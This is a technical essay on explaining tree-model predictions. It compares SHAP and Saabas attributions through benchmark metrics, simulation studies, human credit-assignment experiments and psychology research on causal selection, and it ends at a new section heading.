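| | SHAP | Saabas |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ranked first | cough | fever |
| Average output if we keep only that feature (higher is better) | 50 | 45 |
| Average output if we remove only that feature (lower is better) | 45 | 50 |

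SHAP does better on both tests. In Model A, however, every entry would be 40 whichever symptom came first. The tests depend on the ranking of the attributions and which ones are negative, not on their exact sizes, so we can't use them to decide whether 30 and 30 is a better division than 20 and 40.

The results also depend on how one hides a feature. Lundberg and colleagues used three ways:

- **Mean:** replace the hidden value with the feature's average. This approximates the expected output only if the model is linear, which trees aren't. In Model B, the average cough is 0.5, and a tree that tests whether the value is above 0.5 treats half a cough as no cough. Hiding the cough then lowers the output to 0 instead of 45.
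- **Resampling:** replace the hidden values with those of a random training example, and average the output over 100 draws.
- **Imputation:** estimate the hidden values from the known ones, using the correlations in the data and assuming that the features follow a joint normal distribution. This gives more realistic cases than resampling, but Lundberg and colleagues note that it encourages methods to credit correlated features.

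Combining two kinds of test (keep and remove), three rankings and three ways of hiding features gives 18 metrics. Running time, local accuracy and consistency bring the total to 21. Lundberg and colleagues graded consistency by whether a method has a theoretical guarantee, so Saabas values, which have none, fail that metric by definition.

They applied all 21 metrics to eight explanation methods and three types of model on data from patients with chronic kidney disease. They also applied 13 metrics to two simulated datasets with 60 features each, one with independent features and one with tightly correlated groups. TreeSHAP came first overall on all three datasets.

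It's harder to tell from the summary charts how much better it was, because they rescale each metric to run from the worst method for a given model to the best, so a trivial gap can look as large as a serious one. Lundberg and colleagues add that as the number of trees increases, Saabas values approximate SHAP values better and so perform better.

### Are these tests circular?

Resampling hides features the same way the interventional value function does, so each point on a keep curve estimates $v(S)$, where $S$ is the set of features kept. SHAP values are averages of changes in $v$, so a test scored by $v$ could easily favour them.

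With two features, it always does. If we subtract one Shapley value from the other, the terms for "nothing known" and "both known" cancel, which leaves

$$\phi_1 - \phi_2 = v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}).$$

The feature with the larger Shapley value therefore always gives the higher output when kept alone and lowers the output more when removed. When the test is to choose one feature to keep or remove, interventional SHAP values never pick the worse feature, but Saabas values can, as they do in Model B.

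With three or more features, this guarantee no longer holds. Suppose one feature adds 10 points by itself, while two others add 30 points together but nothing separately, as in XOR. The Shapley values are 10, 15 and 15. If we can keep only one feature and choose it by Shapley value, we keep one of the pair and gain nothing, although the first feature would have added 10 points.

So the benchmark's result isn't guaranteed in advance, and it is useful to someone who wants to know how the output will respond when features are hidden. But it shouldn't persuade a critic who doubts that hiding features is the right way to define credit. Using three ways of hiding features answers this objection only a little, since imputation resembles the conditional value function much as resampling matches the interventional one.

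Another kind of test deletes the features from the data and retrains the model, which avoids giving the model impossible cases. Lundberg and colleagues considered such tests but left them out because they can sometimes mislead. Retraining also produces a different model, so these tests are more informative about the data than about the original model's predictions.

### Tests with a known answer

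Circularity is less of a problem in simulations, where the experimenters decide which features matter. Lundberg and colleagues generated 1,000 datasets with 200 features, only some of which affected the outcome, and included strong three-way interactions. They ranked the features by the average size of their SHAP values, by gain and by shuffling, and counted how many of the true features ranked highest. SHAP values identified more of them than either alternative, both for single trees and for ensembles of ten.

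This is good evidence against gain. It is weaker evidence about Saabas values, because the comparison did not include them and averaging them over a dataset can partly cancel their biases.

The most useful outside comparison is Weyders's (2021) master's thesis at the University of Liège, *Local permutation importances for random forests*, which compared four methods, including Saabas and SHAP values. A third was the local impurity measure of Sutera and colleagues, which credits each test on the path with the drop in uncertainty. Two of that measure's inventors supervised the thesis, so it isn't neutral about every method, but they had no obvious stake in whether Saabas or SHAP did better.

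Weyders first measured how similarly the methods rank the features of each input, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The data had ten features, five of which affected the outcome. These are the average correlations between SHAP and Saabas rankings:

| Trees in the forest | One random feature considered per split | Two random features considered per split |
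|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 500 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The gap between the two methods narrows as trees are added, as the random-tree theorem would suggest, even though these features are numerical and don't meet its conditions. On a second dataset with four features, both methods ranked the same two features highest for every test input. Loecher's finding for random forests is consistent with these results. The census, Alzheimer's and tweet experiments used boosted trees, where adding trees needn't make the methods agree more closely.

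Weyders then trained forests on data from a linear formula with known weights and compared each method's ranking with the true one. SHAP and Saabas values scored almost identically, with correlations of 0.10 to 0.38 depending on the forest's settings. This test was very unlikely to distinguish the two methods, because they agree on additive functions of independent features.

The low scores are also partly an artefact of how Weyders defined a feature's true importance, which was the size of its weight times its value. This definition measures from zero, whereas both methods measure from the average. A feature with an average value should therefore get no credit under either method, but it could rank first under Weyders's definition.

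A harder test used simulated cells in which some genes regulate others. The simulator determines the true regulators by switching a gene off and measuring how its target responds. For nine datasets of 1,000 cells, Weyders trained a forest of 40 trees to predict each gene's activity from the others, then checked whether each method ranked the true regulators highest. The scores below are averages of the nine results in the thesis. AUROC is the chance that a true regulator ranks above a non-regulator, so guessing gives 0.5. AUPR is higher when fewer false regulators rank among the true ones, and guessing gives about 0.02.

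| Method | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.767 | 0.104 |
| Saabas | 0.761 | 0.113 |
| Local impurity | 0.779 | 0.125 |

SHAP scored higher than Saabas on AUROC in seven of the nine datasets, but Saabas scored higher on AUPR in eight. Local impurity, also a path method, had the best average on both measures. The scores depend on both the forest and the attribution method, because no method can identify a regulator that the forest did not detect. Still, this test depends least on any method's own definition of credit, and SHAP has no clear advantage in it.

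### What one explanation reveals about a tree

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation of one prediction tells us about the model. Suppose we know that the model is a decision tree and know its prediction for one input. Many trees would give that prediction, but once we learn the SHAP values for the input, we can rule out every tree that would have given different values. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if this reduces the complexity of the set of possible trees, measured by how well trees in the set can fit random labels.

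They prove that interventional SHAP values are not informative about decision trees in general, but are informative about trees of small depth.

The problem is easy to see with numerical features. To compute $v(S)$ for any set of known features, we run the tree on cases that match the input exactly on at least one feature. Almost no other real case has exactly those values, so a deep tree can cut out a thin slice around each value and output almost anything there. This can change the input's SHAP values drastically while leaving the predictions for nearly all other real cases unchanged. Saabas values can be changed the same way, because a tree can test for the thin slices first, and the node averages inside them can be almost anything.

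Trees grown on ordinary data are unlikely to look like this, so the theorem describes what explanations can guarantee rather than how they usually turn out. The theorem matters most in an audit, where the developer may have reasons to mislead. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers also disclose how simple the model is, or give explanations that hold for a region around the input. They doubt that, without such additions, these methods could satisfy the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act.

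### Equally accurate models, different attributions

Even a faithful explanation of one model may not hold for another that predicts equally well. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained models from three gradient-boosting packages, a random forest and a logistic regression (a linear model) on 24 datasets. Their average accuracies ranged from 79 to 83 per cent. Thackshanaramana compared the SHAP rankings of every pair of models on cases where all five predicted the same class.

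| Pair of models | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two gradient-boosting models | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| Random forest and gradient boosting | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| Tree model and logistic regression | 0.40 to 0.43 |

Of the 93,510 comparisons, 35 per cent had a correlation below 0.5, and in 77 per cent the two models differed on at least one of the top three features. For a set of income predictions, XGBoost's main features were marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination could therefore flag one model and not the other, although both made the same predictions.

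Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, because two models count as agreeing if they predict the same class, even if one assigns it a probability of 51 per cent and the other 99 per cent. Thackshanaramana also used TreeSHAP for the trees and a sampling method for logistic regression, so differences in the value function may account for part of the gap between the trees and logistic regression.

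Repeated runs of TreeSHAP on the same model and input gave identical values, as expected from an exact algorithm. Thackshanaramana also retrained XGBoost with different random seeds and found a correlation of 1.000. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the seeds probably didn't change the model. The result doesn't show that attributions would stay the same after retraining on a new sample of data.

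The choice between SHAP and Saabas values may thus matter less than the choice of model. In Weyders's larger forests, the two methods' rankings had correlations above 0.9, while here the correlation between SHAP rankings from two different tree models averaged 0.68. The datasets differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

Thackshanaramana suggests checking an explanation of a case by training several accurate models and averaging the correlations between their SHAP rankings for that case. In a test with four models, a fifth agreed with them 89 per cent of the time when their average correlation was above 0.7, but only 34 per cent of the time when it was below 0.5.

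## Experiments in which people divided the credit

People can work out for themselves how to divide the credit in a tree with only two tests. In an experiment that relied on this, SHAP's developers described a very simple model to people, asked them to divide the credit for one of its outputs, and treated the most common answer as correct. They assumed, as Lundberg and Lee explained in 2017, that a good explanation of a model should agree with explanations from people who understand it.

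They published three such studies between 2017 and 2019, all with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Shapley values matched the most common answer each time, and Saabas values often didn't. But a much simpler rule, splitting the credit equally among the features that had any effect, would have done as well as Shapley values in every task except one.

### A sickness score and a shared prize

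In 2017, Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the credit for a sickness score of 2 between two symptoms, fever and cough. The score was 0 for someone with neither symptom, 5 for someone with only one, and 2 for someone with both.

If we count from a healthy person, whichever symptom comes first adds 5 points and the other then takes away 3. Each symptom's Shapley value is the average of 5 and −3, which is 1. A path attribution uses only one order, so a tree with fever at the root would give 5 to the fever and −3 to the cough.

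Another 52 people read a short story about three men who earned money together based on the best score among them. The first man got five questions right, the second got four and the third got none, so they made \$5. If the first man joins before the second, he brings in all \$5 and the second adds nothing. If the second man joins first, he brings in \$4 and the first adds \$1. Averaging over the orders gives Shapley values of \$3, \$2 and \$0. A method that used a single order would give either \$5, \$0 and \$0 or \$1, \$4 and \$0.

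Lundberg and Lee compared people's answers with SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT, but not with Saabas values, and found much stronger agreement with SHAP than with the other two. A conference reviewer of their paper described SHAP's match as perfect, which implies that the most common answers were 1 and 1 for the symptoms and \$3, \$2 and \$0 for the men.

The sickness question was hard for LIME to get right. People were asked to divide a score of 2, which encourages answers that add up to 2, but LIME doesn't guarantee that its numbers add up to the output. It fits a linear model that gives more weight to cases close to the one it explains. For example, if each missing symptom halves a case's weight, the fitted model gives each symptom −1/3. LIME still treats the two symptoms alike, as people did, but its numbers don't add up to 2.

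### Model A's 60 points

The 2018 study was the first of the three to compare people's answers with Saabas values. Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people the tree of Model A, in which the risk is 80 for a patient with both a fever and a cough and 0 for everyone else. They told the participants that one person's risk had gone up from 20 to 80 when both symptoms were found, and asked them to divide the 60-point rise as they thought best. They did not select participants for machine learning expertise and put no constraints on the answers.

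The most common answer was to split the credit 30 and 30, which is also the Shapley answer. A smaller group gave more credit to the fever, which the tree tests first. The smallest group gave more to the cough, as the Saabas method does by giving 20 to the fever and 40 to the cough.

This is the most direct evidence that people don't naturally assign credit the way the Saabas method does. The participants could see the tree, and most of those who didn't split the credit equally gave more to the fever, whereas the Saabas method gives more to the cough. They may have assumed that the test at the top is the most important, or reasoned that a cough makes no difference unless the patient also has a fever. Campbell and colleagues' Eject value function also favors the fever, giving it 40 and the cough 20.

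But the task also made an equal split much easier to reach than the Saabas answer. Participants needed to know that the average risk among patients with a fever is 40 to arrive at 20 and 40. Lundberg and colleagues describe telling them only the starting risk of 20 and the final risk of 80. Participants could work out the 40 from the tree by assuming that half of the patients with a fever also have a cough, but few would think to do this. An equal split of 30 and 30 only required them to notice that the rule needs both symptoms and divide the increase of 60 by two.

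### Twelve cases

The largest set of tasks came in 2019, when Lundberg and colleagues asked 33 English-speaking people in the United States to explain four sickness scores. Each score used fever and cough and ignored a third symptom, headache. A fever always added 2 points and so did a cough. Three of the scores also added 6 points for certain combinations:

| Score | Neither fever nor cough | Only one of them | Both |
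|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| OR | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| XOR | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| SUM | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The participants, who did not see the names in the first column, explained each score for three patients. One had only a headache, one had a headache and a cough, and one had all three symptoms. In each of these 12 cases, the participants allocated "blame" for the score among the three symptoms and could enter any numbers.

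Lundberg and colleagues write that the OR score added the 6 points when either symptom was present "but not both", which is XOR, and they give no separate rule for XOR. They probably merged two rules into one by mistake. The benchmark code in SHAP's *experiments.py* lists OR and XOR as separate sets of cases, so the OR row in the table uses the ordinary meaning of OR. If the participants saw the rule as written, the OR row should match the XOR row, and the study tested only three different scores.

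For each case, Lundberg and colleagues took the most popular allocation as the human consensus. They measured a method's error by adding up how far its three attributions were from the consensus. They used a healthy population as the baseline, so the methods divided the whole score. They report that the Shapley-based methods agreed with the consensus in all 12 cases, while Saabas values differed from it in three.

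Because the Shapley values matched the consensus, we can find the consensus by computing them. All three failures involve the patient with every symptom. These are the predictions for that patient if the tree tests fever first:

| Score | Points to divide | Shapley: fever, cough | Saabas: fever, cough | Saabas error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 10 | 5, 5 | 2, 8 | 6 |
| OR | 10 | 5, 5 | 8, 2 | 6 |
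| XOR | 4 | 2, 2 | 8, −4 | 12 |
| SUM | 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0 |

Both methods give the headache 0. They also agree on the other eight cases, which were very easy. Patients with only a headache have a score of 0, so there is nothing to divide. For patients with a headache and a cough, the whole score comes from the cough. The comparison between the two methods therefore depends on only three of the 12 cases.

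The Saabas values in the table depend on an assumption about the average at the fever node. In an entirely healthy population, nobody reaches that node, so it has no average. If a few people have a fever, and a share $q$ of them also have a cough, the node average for the AND score is $2 + 8q$, so the fever gets $2 + 8q$ points and the cough gets $8 - 8q$. The table uses $q = 0$, which is approximately right if both symptoms are rare and independent. SUM isn't among the reported failures, which fits this assumption, because a larger $q$ would make the Saabas values unequal for SUM too.

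No choice of $q$ would make the Saabas method match the consensus for all of AND, OR and XOR. It would match for AND if $q$ were exactly 3/8, but it always gives the fever at least 8 of the 10 points for OR and never gives the cough a positive share for XOR.

Putting cough at the root wouldn't help either, since this only swaps the two numbers in each pair. But a forest with equal numbers of both trees would match people in all 12 cases, because the average of each pair is the Shapley value. The participants' answers are evidence against using a single tree's order to divide credit, but weaker evidence about large random forests, where Saabas and SHAP values tend to be close.

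*From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, by Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, is the journal version of the 2019 paper and repeats the result for 12 scenarios. The two papers should count as one experiment.

### An equal split fits almost everything

Fever and cough affect the score in exactly the same way in the three cases where the Saabas method fails, in Model A, and in the 2017 sickness score. A participant could therefore get all of these right without thinking about orders or averages, by ignoring symptoms that make no difference and splitting the score equally among the rest.

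Kumar and colleagues used this rule, an equal split, to show what the axioms allow without additivity. It is useless as an explanation in general, but it would have scored perfectly on the 2019 benchmark. SHAP's code does not list an equal split among the methods for these cases, though it does list Saabas values, gain, LIME, two versions of TreeSHAP and random attributions.

We can say exactly which axioms the 12 cases test. Any method that satisfies local accuracy, missingness and symmetry must match the consensus in all of them:

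- With only a headache, no symptom has any effect on the score, so each gets 0 by missingness.
- With a headache and a cough, the headache and the absent fever have no effect, so the cough gets the whole score by local accuracy.
- With all three symptoms, the headache gets 0, and the fever and cough get equal shares by symmetry.

None of these studies tested consistency or additivity. Testing consistency would require showing people two versions of a model, such as Models A and B, and checking whether they give the cough more credit in the version that relies on it more. The studies therefore offer no support for consistency, the property that Lundberg and colleagues emphasise most when they argue against Saabas values.

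The experiments do support symmetry, which the 2017 theorem left out but the case for 30 and 30 needs. An equal split fits the results too, but that isn't a problem if we only want to choose between Shapley and Saabas values, because the Saabas method fails either way.

In the journal version, Lundberg and colleagues confuse this point by saying that missingness corresponds to both null effects and symmetry in game theory. They also call it a trivial property that all earlier explanation methods satisfy. But Saabas values are an earlier method, and their three failures in the human cases are failures of symmetry.

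The equal split does little to support the broader claim that Shapley values match human intuition. Someone who splits 10 points into 5 and 5 may be averaging over orders, as Shapley values do, or may think that two causes should share the credit equally. The two approaches give different answers when one feature matters more than the other.

### What the prize task adds

The three men's prize is the only task in which Shapley values and an equal split disagree. Several rules that a person might plausibly use give these amounts:

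| Rule | First man (5 right) | Second man (4 right) | Third man (0 right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | \$3.00 | \$2.00 | \$0 |
| Equal split among all three | \$1.67 | \$1.67 | \$1.67 |
| Equal split between the two who scored | \$2.50 | \$2.50 | \$0 |
| Everything to the winner | \$5.00 | \$0 | \$0 |
| In proportion to scores | \$2.78 | \$2.22 | \$0 |

The most common answer was \$3, \$2 and \$0, so equal splitting can't explain everything people did in these studies. This is the best evidence in the three papers that people's answers resemble Shapley values in particular. People also didn't give everything to the winner, even though the second man's four correct answers made no difference to the final amount.

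But dividing the money in proportion to the scores, as in the last row of the table, gives almost the same amounts as the Shapley value, and exactly the same amounts if people round to whole dollars. This is also a very natural choice when a story includes a score for each man. So we can't tell from this task whether people thought about what each man added to the group or just gave more money to the man with the higher score.

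With other scores, the two rules would have given different shares. Suppose the men got 12, 6 and 6 questions right and earned \$12. Any of them could have brought in the first \$6, so the Shapley value splits it equally among the three. Only the first man could have brought in the other \$6, so he gets all of it. The Shapley values are therefore \$8, \$2 and \$2. The proportional shares are \$6, \$3 and \$3, and an equal split gives \$4 each.

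### The baseline hidden in the question

In the 2019 study, Lundberg and colleagues asked people to divide the score itself, but SHAP values divide only its difference from the baseline. The two tasks are the same if the baseline is 0, as it is for a healthy population. With any other baseline, SHAP values would have failed all 12 cases, because they would have added up to the wrong total.

For example, suppose half of the population has a fever and half has a cough, independently. The average AND score is then 3.5. A patient with neither symptom scores 0, and the SHAP values are −1.75 for each missing symptom. The human consensus for this patient was 0 for everything. Both are right in one sense, since the SHAP values account for the difference between the patient's score and the average, while the participants were explaining a score of zero.

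The healthy baseline was a fair match for the question people were given. But analysts usually compute SHAP values against an average over the training data or a background dataset, so agreement in this study doesn't mean that people would find those values intuitive. The 2018 study is closer to ordinary use because its instructions gave an average risk of 20 as the starting point, but it covered only one patient, the one with both symptoms.

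SHAP's documentation includes an example where people might disagree with the method. In *Explaining a simple OR function*, a model outputs 1 for anyone who is young or female, and the average output is 0.76. For a young boy, the SHAP values are 0.385 for being young and −0.145 for not being female. The documentation acknowledges that one could argue for giving his sex no credit, because knowing that he is young is enough to determine the output. It explains that SHAP values also count the effect a feature has when the other features are unknown.

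The 2019 study included a very similar case, the OR score for a patient with a cough but no fever. With a healthy baseline, the missing fever changes nothing, so it gets 0, which removes the possible disagreement. With the half-and-half population, the SHAP values would be −1.75 for the missing fever and 3.25 for the cough. It would be useful to know whether people who start from an average score also give negative credit to a missing fever.

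### A reviewer's objection

When Lundberg and Lee submitted the 2017 paper to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, one reviewer called their argument that SHAP values are a superior form of explanation "contentious". The reviewer also wrote that the case studies had "been chosen to favor SHAP".

The reviewer's counterexample came from image recognition. A neural network may contain a filter whose output is positive if part of an image matches some pattern well enough, and 0 otherwise. If the output is 0, a person might say that none of the pixels matter, because the image as a whole did not match. The SHAP values may still be positive for pixels that resemble the pattern and negative for the others, even if the image is random noise.

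Model A has the same structure. If we write 1 for a symptom that is present and 0 for one that is absent, its output is

$$80 \times \max(0,\ \text{fever} + \text{cough} - 1).$$

The output is 0 unless the patient fits the pattern of having both a fever and a cough. For a patient with only a cough, the SHAP values are −30 for the missing fever and +10 for the cough. The reviewer imagined a person who would give each 0 because the patient doesn't fit the pattern. The 2018 study didn't test this case, because it asked only about the patient with both symptoms.

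The reviewer still thought the paper's other contributions were strong enough for acceptance, and later added a note that Lundberg and Lee had addressed the concerns and corrected the issues. In that note, the reviewer didn't explain how they had dealt with the human cases. The reviewer had also complained that an experiment on images of digits left out LIME, and the published version includes LIME. But the paper's evidence about human intuition still consists of the two tasks. The reviewer's acceptance of the revisions is therefore more a reason to trust the paper as a whole than an answer to the counterexample.

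### What the most common answer leaves out

All three studies compare each method's result to people's most common answer instead of the average, which makes an equal split more likely to be the benchmark. People who want to divide 10 points equally all write 5 and 5, but those who think the cough deserves more can differ on how much more, so their answers vary.

Suppose that 12 of 33 participants write 5 and 5, while seven write 4 and 6, seven write 3 and 7, and seven write 2 and 8. The most common answer, 5 and 5, would be the consensus, although 21 of the 33 gave the cough more. The average would be about 3.7 for the fever and 6.3 for the cough. This invented example shows why we need the full distribution of answers to know what people think. The averages might not have helped the Saabas method in 2018, when more people gave the larger share to the fever than to the cough.

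The samples are also small. If half of 33 participants give some answer, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share in the wider population runs from about 33 to 67 per cent. That is enough to show that the answer is popular, but not that most people would give it. In 2019, the same people answered questions about all four scores, and someone who decided early to split everything equally could have used that rule throughout, so the 12 cases are not independent tests.

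The wording of the tasks may also have affected people's answers. People had to assign credit in the 2017 tasks, divide a rise in risk in the 2018 task, and allocate blame in the 2019 task. Saying that a cough deserves −4 points of blame sounds odd, even if saying that it lowered a score from 8 to 4 sounds natural. The answer fields allowed negative numbers, but a person who thinks of blame as something to share out may never consider them. This could have made people's answers less likely to match the Saabas method's in the XOR case, where it gives 8 and −4.

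The studies assumed that explanations should agree with people who understand the model. With only two symptoms, most participants probably did understand it, but the 2018 and 2019 papers don't mention checking. Presenting a tree as a "sickness score" also makes it easier to think of the model as a rule, such as "2 points for each symptom and 6 more for both". Someone who thinks of it this way has no order of tests to follow, so the path method would be unlikely to occur to them.

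### A task that could tell the rules apart

A better test with the same kind of score would be easy to design. Suppose that a healthy person scores 0, a fever alone scores 6, a cough alone scores 2, and the two together score 16. Participants would divide the 16 points of a patient with both.

| Rule | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 10 | 6 |
| Saabas, fever at the root | 6 | 10 |
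| Saabas, cough at the root | 14 | 2 |
| Equal split | 8 | 8 |
| In proportion to each symptom's effect alone | 12 | 4 |

Each rule gives a different whole-number answer, so rounding won't make two rules look the same. Researchers could show half of the participants a tree with fever at the root and the other half a tree with cough at the root. If people care about the order of the tests, the two groups should give different answers. If they average over orders, both groups should give answers near 10 and 6. Many people might still split the credit equally, 8 and 8, and economists have tested equal splits directly against Shapley values.

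## What psychology and economics find about human credit assignment

Economists have tested the Shapley value against an equal split by asking people to share out money. In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2020), 286 people decided how three others should divide what they could earn together. The deciders received a fixed fee, so they had no financial stake in the division.

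In one version, three musicians can play as a duo or a trio but not alone. The trio earns \$900. Musicians 1 and 2 would earn \$800 as a duo, musicians 1 and 3 would earn \$600, and musicians 2 and 3 would earn \$400.

| Division | Musician 1 | Musician 2 | Musician 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | \$300 | \$300 | \$300 |
| Shapley value | \$400 | \$300 | \$200 |
| Average answer (85 people) | \$374 | \$296 | \$231 |

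A path attribution uses a single order of arrival, and would give the first musician nothing because nobody can earn anything alone. If the musicians join in numerical order, they get \$0, \$800 and \$100, which is far from the average answer.

Two other versions used real recipients and a tenth of the money. In one, the recipients answered quiz questions to earn the items that determined what each group was worth. In the other, they got the same items at random. All three versions used the same seven games, differing only in scale. The last game was completely symmetric, and de Clippel and Rozen dropped the 12 people who divided it unequally.

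The average answers were close to a weighted average of the equal split and the Shapley value. The best-fitting weight on the Shapley value was 37 per cent in both small-money versions and 61 per cent in the musicians' version. This weight alone accounted for about 98 per cent or more of the variation in how far the average answers departed from an equal split. Whether recipients had earned their items made almost no difference.

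Individuals varied much more. De Clippel and Rozen matched each person to one of four weights on the Shapley value: 0 (an equal split), 1/3, 2/3 or 1 (the pure Shapley value). The equal split best described 38 per cent of people in the quiz version, 51 per cent in the random version and 20 per cent in the musicians' version. The pure Shapley value best described 5, 11 and 20 per cent respectively.

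### Which axioms people follow

On average, the answers satisfied symmetry and mostly satisfied additivity. In one game, recipient 1 could earn \$40 with either of the others, and all three together also earned \$40. A second game was the same except that all three together earned \$70. If people would split an extra \$30 equally, additivity implies that each recipient should get \$10 more in the second game. In the quiz version, the averages for recipients 1, 2 and 3 rose from \$17.70, \$11.42 and \$10.88 to \$27.71, \$21.57 and \$20.72.

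Deciders clearly violated missingness, which requires that a recipient who adds nothing gets nothing. In a game with \$60 to divide, recipient 3 added nothing to any group but still got an average of \$11.34 in the quiz version. Depending on the version, about a third of deciders or fewer gave this recipient nothing.

The result also counts against consistency, the main axiom used to argue against Saabas values, because consistency implies missingness when combined with local accuracy and symmetry, both of which the average answers respected. De Clippel and Rozen report support for "monotonicity", but they mean a weaker condition, that the members of a group get more if that group's earnings rise and nothing else changes.

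### When people can earn something alone

Nobody in those games could earn anything alone, whereas in most models a single feature usually shifts the expected output. In *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, d'Eon and Larson (2020) removed this restriction. They asked 75 crowd workers, then another 74, to divide 60 gold pieces among three people playing a video game.

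In one of the games, player A can earn 10 alone, while B and C can earn nothing alone. A and B can earn 40 together, A and C 10, B and C 20, and all three 60. The Shapley value gives A and B 25 each and C 10. B gets as much as A despite earning nothing alone, because B adds 50 to what the other two can earn together, while A adds only 40. But most people's answers lay between an equal split and giving everything to A.

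D'Eon and Larson also built sets of games with identical Shapley values but different sources of inequality. People divided the gold more unequally when the players differed in what they could earn alone than when they differed in what they could earn in pairs.

Symmetry held up well, with 87 per cent of the relevant divisions respecting it. Missingness did worse than before, since only 11 per cent of divisions gave nothing to a player who added nothing. Additivity also failed. Under additivity, raising every player's solo earnings by 5 and leaving all other amounts alone shouldn't change the division. Only 58 per cent of the comparisons between such games passed, and most of those came from people who always split equally.

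The mix of equal split and Shapley value therefore looks less general than de Clippel and Rozen's fit suggests. In d'Eon and Larson's second experiment, the main direction of people's answers was compatible with this mix in only three games. If the same habit carries over to explanations, people will overvalue what a feature does alone. The setting may have encouraged equal splits, though. One participant remarked that players of such games usually share their loot evenly, regardless of what each contributed.

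### Rare causes and common causes

Psychologists have mostly studied what people identify as the cause of an event, rather than how they divide credit among several causes. When lightning sets a forest on fire, people say the lightning caused the fire, although the fire also needed oxygen. Psychologists call this choice among known causes causal selection.

*Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes how the rarity of events affects which ones people see as causes. If an outcome needs two events, people call an event more of a cause when it is rare, and less of a cause when the other event is rare. If either event would be enough, people call an event less of a cause when it is rare. Icard and colleagues predicted this last pattern and then found it in two studies.

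In *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019) measured these effects with a game in which Joe draws a ball from each of two boxes. In the first experiment, he wins a dollar only if he draws a green ball from the left box and a blue one from the right. He draws both, and participants rate from 1 to 9 how much they agree that drawing the green ball caused him to win. The probabilities of green and blue each took ten values, from 0.1 to 1, and 999 people gave almost 5,000 ratings. Participants agreed more when green was rarer and when blue was more common.

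In the second experiment, with 1,013 people, either ball was enough to win, and Joe again drew both. This time agreement was lower when green was rarer, although the effect was smaller than in the first experiment.

We can compare this with the attribution methods by changing the probabilities in the fever and cough example. Suppose that 10 per cent of patients have a fever and 90 per cent have a cough, independently. The model outputs 100 if the rule is satisfied and 0 otherwise, so the baseline is 9 for AND and 91 for OR. A patient with both symptoms gets these attributions, with the fever's first in each pair:

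| Rule | Shapley | Saabas, fever at the root | Saabas, cough at the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 85.5, 5.5 | 81, 10 | 90, 1 |
| OR | 4.5, 4.5 | 9, 0 | 0, 9 |

For AND, learning of the fever raises the expected output by 81 if it comes first and by 90 if it comes second, which averages to 85.5. The rare symptom gets most of the credit, as it does from people. If the fever has probability $p$ and the cough has probability $q$, the fever's Shapley value is

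$$100 \times \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)(1+q).$$

The fever's Shapley value rises when the fever becomes rarer and when the cough becomes more common, which matches both patterns that Morris and colleagues found for AND.

The formula doesn't match people's ratings in detail. When blue was certain, people rated green about the same whether its probability was 0.1 or 0.9, but the corresponding credit under the formula falls from 90 to 10 over that range.

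For OR, each symptom's Shapley value is $100 \times \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)(1-q)$, so the two symptoms always get equal credit. If the fever's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while the cough's stays at 0.9, the fever's Shapley value rises from 2.5 to 4.5, whereas people give the fever less credit as it becomes less likely.

The shares are equal because of symmetry. Knowing that a patient has either symptom makes the output certain to be 100, so the two symptoms play the same part in the value function however rare each one is. An attribution that gave the rare symptom less credit would have to break symmetry or use another value function. The Shapley value does match a smaller effect in the OR experiment, where people rated green lower when blue was more common.

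### Why rarity matters

Icard and colleagues propose that both patterns arise because people imagine alternatives in proportion to how likely they are. People would then mostly imagine that a rare event didn't happen and ask whether the outcome would still have occurred. They would mostly imagine that a common event did happen and ask whether it would usually be enough to produce the outcome.

Under AND, the patient would not have had the outcome without the fever, so the fever seems decisive. The cough seems weak because most patients with a cough have no fever. Under OR, a cough is always enough, so the patient would have had the outcome even without the fever. In the simplified version of this model that Morris and colleagues tested, the fever scores 0.99 and the cough 0.19 under AND, and the fever scores 0.10 and the cough 0.90 under OR.

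This model's scores had a correlation of 0.73 with people's average ratings in the AND experiment and 0.64 in the OR experiment. A much simpler measure, the rise in the probability of the outcome when one learns that the event happened, did equally well in the AND experiment. This rise is the Saabas value of a feature at the root. But the measure treats each event as if it were at the root, and a tree has only one root. In the fever and cough example, the two root values under AND are 81 and 1, which add up to 82 instead of the 91 points to be divided. The measure also fails under OR, where it gives a rare event more credit although people give it less.

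Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, suggest instead that people imagine alternatives that are likely but also close to what happened, and call an event a cause if it is highly correlated with the outcome across those alternatives. Such judgements would be useful because they pick out causes likely to work again in other situations. If we ignore closeness and use only the prior probabilities, the correlation with the outcome under AND is 0.94 for fever and 0.10 for cough, and the two values swap under OR.

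Tree-building software that minimises squared error puts the symptom most strongly correlated with the outcome at the root. With these probabilities, it would test the fever first under AND and the cough first under OR. The Saabas values would then be 81 for the fever and 10 for the cough under AND, and 0 for the fever and 9 for the cough under OR. Under both rules, they would give more credit to the same symptom as people do, whereas the Shapley value does so only under AND.

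However, this agreement depends on the probabilities. If the fever has probability 0.4 and the cough 0.5, the software still tests the fever first under AND, but the Saabas method gives the fever 30 points and the more common cough 50. The Shapley values are 45 for the fever and 35 for the cough, which again favour the rarer symptom.

### Three causes, and causes in pairs

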